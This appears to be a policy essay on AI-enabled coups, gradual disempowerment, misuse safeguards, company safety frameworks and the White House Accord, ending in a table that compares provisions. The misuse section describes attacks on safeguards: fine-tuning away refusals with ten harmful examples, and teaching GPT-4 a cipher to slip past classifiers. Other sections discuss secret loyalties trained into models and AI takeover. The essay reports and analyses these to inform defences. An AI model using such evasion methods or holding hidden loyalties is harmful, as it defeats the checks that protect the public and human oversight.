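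Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to that one person. The leaders of an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later buys, and those models might pass the loyalty on to the AI systems they help build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons that nobody else could match.

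Rules that keep humans in the police and the army would make AI that is openly loyal to a would-be dictator much less useful to him or her. The deep technical access that developers need to build AI representatives would also help outsiders look for secret loyalties in AI models. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for such loyalties, training AI to refuse to help with coups, and ensuring that no one person controls enough military AI to stage one.

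Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that AI companies restrict how their employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", can use their models once AI can automate research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own.

In a comment on Greenblatt's post, one of the writers of *The Intelligence Curse* called coups the most sudden way the same loss of leverage could happen. But a safeguard against coups can fail to prevent a gradual loss. AI soldiers trained to obey the law might refuse to help a general overthrow parliament but would still enforce laws by which parliament gradually handed its powers to AI.

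### Retraining can remove misuse safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this cheaply. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got around the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A developer who fine-tuned a model to negotiate rents might therefore make it more willing to explain how to grow a pathogen.

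Greenblatt acknowledges this problem in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* and thinks mass casualties would be worse than gradual disempowerment. He proposes separate protections against misuse, with tight restrictions on bioweapons and similar dangers. AI companies would comply with a common standard for misuse, then sell access to their models on terms that gave them little control over other uses. At a minimum, they would have to be transparent about their terms and their process for banning users.

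He doesn't explain how this layer would work. One option is a classifier, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic already uses classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users. Because the two models are separate, a developer could change every weight in the main model without altering the classifier.

Classifiers can still fail. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-4 a code, then sent it harmful requests written in that code. GPT-4 complied 99% of the time, answering in the same code, and neither classifiers nor inspection of the training data detected the attack. The company hosting a model could refuse to train it on text that nobody can read, but a medical developer might have good reasons to use unusual data, such as genetic sequences.

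Safeguards against misuse have to scan conversations that an AI representative should keep confidential. The AI's host could limit the loss of confidentiality by scanning automatically, blocking dangerous replies and keeping no record of the rest. But this would make it harder to notice someone who spread a dangerous project across many harmless-looking questions.

The definition of misuse could also restrict what an AI representative can do for its user. Blocking help with bioweapons would not affect ordinary work such as negotiating a lease, but blocking help with hacking could, because checking whether an employer's app is spying on the user takes some of the same skills. A government that disliked such checks could classify them as a cyber threat. A short list of prohibited uses in law, with a right of appeal to a court, would be harder to broaden than a company's terms of service.

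Greenblatt's other option, giving copies of a model to several secure hosts, would be expensive for the most dangerous models. Anthropic's policy suggests that a model able to replace the rare experts needed for new biological weapons would probably require security around level 4 of RAND's five-level scale. Level 4 is meant to stop most attacks by leading state hackers, and few hosts could meet it. A plan could allow full fine-tuning of less dangerous models and only limited changes to the most dangerous ones. People might then have weaker representatives than the companies they bargained with. In the experiments on mismatched agents, people with weaker agents lost part of the value of their deals.

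Hosted fine-tuning is still safer than publishing a model's weights, because a host can cut off a customer it catches making weapons, whereas nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that hosted fine-tuning could let the public safely use models whose weights are too dangerous to release.

### One guarded project or many competitors?

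Governments could supervise one AI project more easily than ten. If each of ten developers independently had a 1% chance of a catastrophic lapse in a given year, the chance of at least one lapse would be almost 10%. But whoever ran a single project would have enormous power, and no competitor could reveal that they were abusing it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they recommend distributing data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Plan A would also spread control. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing, so there would be no single global regulator.

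A safety authority with narrow powers could work within such a system. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries aren't diverting uranium to weapons, but it doesn't run their power stations or decide who gets the electricity. An AI safety authority could likewise block a dangerous training run without deciding whom a representative must be loyal to or which firms could compete. Its emergency powers should expire unless a legislature renews them, because the authority could use an AI emergency as an excuse to keep them.

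Slowing down AI research could also make people lose their jobs sooner. Kokotajlo suggests limits that might, for example, require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. He would prefer them to automate other jobs first and their own last. The limits would delay superintelligence and let voters see the effect on jobs while AI was still easier to control. But they would also put more AI into other workplaces, so a plan that included them would need its dividend and reserved decisions ready early.

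### What should come first?

The case for dealing with takeover first is that every provision depends on preventing it, because a dividend or a vote is worth nothing if AI systems have seized control. Greenblatt thinks misalignment is pretty likely to disempower everyone, and that war, terrorism or an accidental release of bioweapons could kill many people. But he doubts that gradual disempowerment would cause huge numbers of deaths.

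There may not be much time. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the current race continues. If researchers learn to align AI systems, those systems could help people solve the remaining problems.

However, some provisions may be possible only before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after the arrival of human-level AI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. They expect technology to speed up much more than politics. If AI packed a century of progress into a decade, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of technological change.

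Workers who wait for researchers to solve alignment before demanding a constitutional right to a dividend may no longer be able to strike for it effectively. Ratification could also take years. The fastest amendment to the US constitution, which lowered the voting age to 18, took 100 days to ratify in 1971. The Equal Rights Amendment was still three states short of ratification when its deadline passed in 1982, ten years after Congress approved it.

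Davidson and colleagues give another reason to act early. Leaders don't yet know who will control the most powerful AI, so even the most ambitious of them have reason to support limits on it. A leader who was clearly ahead would have much less reason to agree to them.

Gradual disempowerment lacks the clear chain of events that makes some other dangers easier to work on. The *Intelligence Curse* writer who commented on Greenblatt's post thinks it is still worth resisting. The writer compares it to communism in the 1950s, which people were right to oppose even before there was a consensus that market economies would produce better living standards.

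Takeover safeguards and provisions against gradual disempowerment probably compete more for politicians' attention than for experts, since few alignment researchers would otherwise work on tax law. Combining the two in one bill could win support, because a dividend would give voters something in return for slower progress. But it could also unite companies that object only to the tax with companies that object only to the safety rules. Passing two separate bills in the same session would reduce that risk.

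Takeover safeguards should usually take priority when a provision directly conflicts with them, for example when a representative would need unsafe access to a dangerous model. Most provisions don't conflict. A law that requires human police officers uses no computing power that safety researchers need, and a small levy doesn't depend on solving alignment. Cities can also start testing deliberation tools now. The same commenter argued that governments are more likely to adopt a new method of coordination if others have already tried it at scale.

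### Company frameworks and the White House Accord

Leading AI companies publish frameworks on the dangers they test for and how they plan to respond. Anthropic's policy, last updated in July 2026, sets thresholds for AI that helps people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, AI that replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. The policy has no threshold for gradual disempowerment, though Anthropic says its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society address other concerns.

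One way to cross the research threshold is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic uses this as a warning about security and runaway progress, but it also shows whether a company still needs its most skilled employees. If employers ran similar tests for accountants, civil servants and soldiers, governments could use the results to trigger a dividend or a staffing rule.

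OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if its dangers are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Gradual disempowerment could be irreversible, but it probably wouldn't count as measurable. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber capabilities.

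*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI deal with misalignment or loss of control. xAI, for instance, tests for deception and sycophancy. In this context, loss of control usually means that people can't restrain an AI. The paper instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it without any AI gaining it.

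Under that definition, people must also be able to change their goals, notice what is happening and act on it. A town's AI might follow every instruction honestly, and so pass a test for deception, but still leave residents unable to do these things because nobody remembers how the water system works or what the alternatives were.

This gap could carry over into law, since company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The AI Act at least also requires systems to allow human oversight.

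On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee should then check that these controls work. None of the layers deals with jobs, income, ownership or which decisions people should make.

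Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. Still, Arnold & Porter warn that a company that breaks its public commitments could face legal action for deceiving customers or investors. The Accord suggests that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors could also look for secret loyalties and report how many of a company's decisions AI makes. The board committees would be less suited to this, because directors answer mainly to shareholders, who may profit when AI replaces people.

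Companies could make some commitments without waiting for a new law. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors. AI companies could also promise to keep people in charge of major business decisions as long as their main rivals do the same. That would remove some of the competitive pressure to automate those decisions, though each company would need a way to check that the others were keeping the promise.

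### The provisions compared

The ratings below are rough judgements, because nobody has tried most of these provisions on a national scale. "Good" means a provision does well on a test. The misuse column includes coups. Most of the deadlines depend on when people lose their leverage, which could happen well before AI is capable of a takeover.

| Provision | Evasion | Lone country | Burden shifting | Obsolescence | Takeover risk | Misuse risk | When it must start |
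|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few important decisions reserved for humans | Fair, if inspectors test reviewers with planted errors | Good, except in combat | Fair | Good | Lower, if software enforces approval | Slightly lower | Now |
| Human police and soldiers | Fair | Good for police, poor for armies | Good, because many people share the power to refuse | Good | Slightly lower | Lower, especially for coups | Before these forces automate |
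| Minimum human votes in decision-making bodies | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Slightly lower | Little effect | Before AI gains votes or sets agendas |
| Citizens' assemblies that can force a national vote | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Little effect | Little effect | Pilots now, and the legal right while governments still need citizens |
| AI representatives with deep model access | Fair | Fair | Fair, if users choose the provider | Fair, because people still need something to bargain with | Unclear, since access may expose secret loyalties but creates more models to supervise | Higher without a strong misuse layer | While most people still have jobs |
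| AI dividend | Fair | Fair | Poor, but better with constitutional protection | Good | Little effect, unless it makes voters oppose limits on chips | Little effect | A small levy now, with larger payments as jobs disappear |
| Public ownership of AI companies | Fair | Good | Fair, if citizens direct the votes | Fair, because the fund must keep acquiring new companies | Unclear, since the public could vote for safety but would profit from faster growth | Little effect | While AI companies still need public support |
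| Bar on AI-held assets | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Probably lower | Slightly lower | Before AI systems accumulate wealth |
| Registration, human owners and insurance for automated firms | Fair | Good for firms that sell locally | Fair | Good | Slightly lower | Lower, because victims can identify who is responsible | Before automated firms dominate any essential industry |
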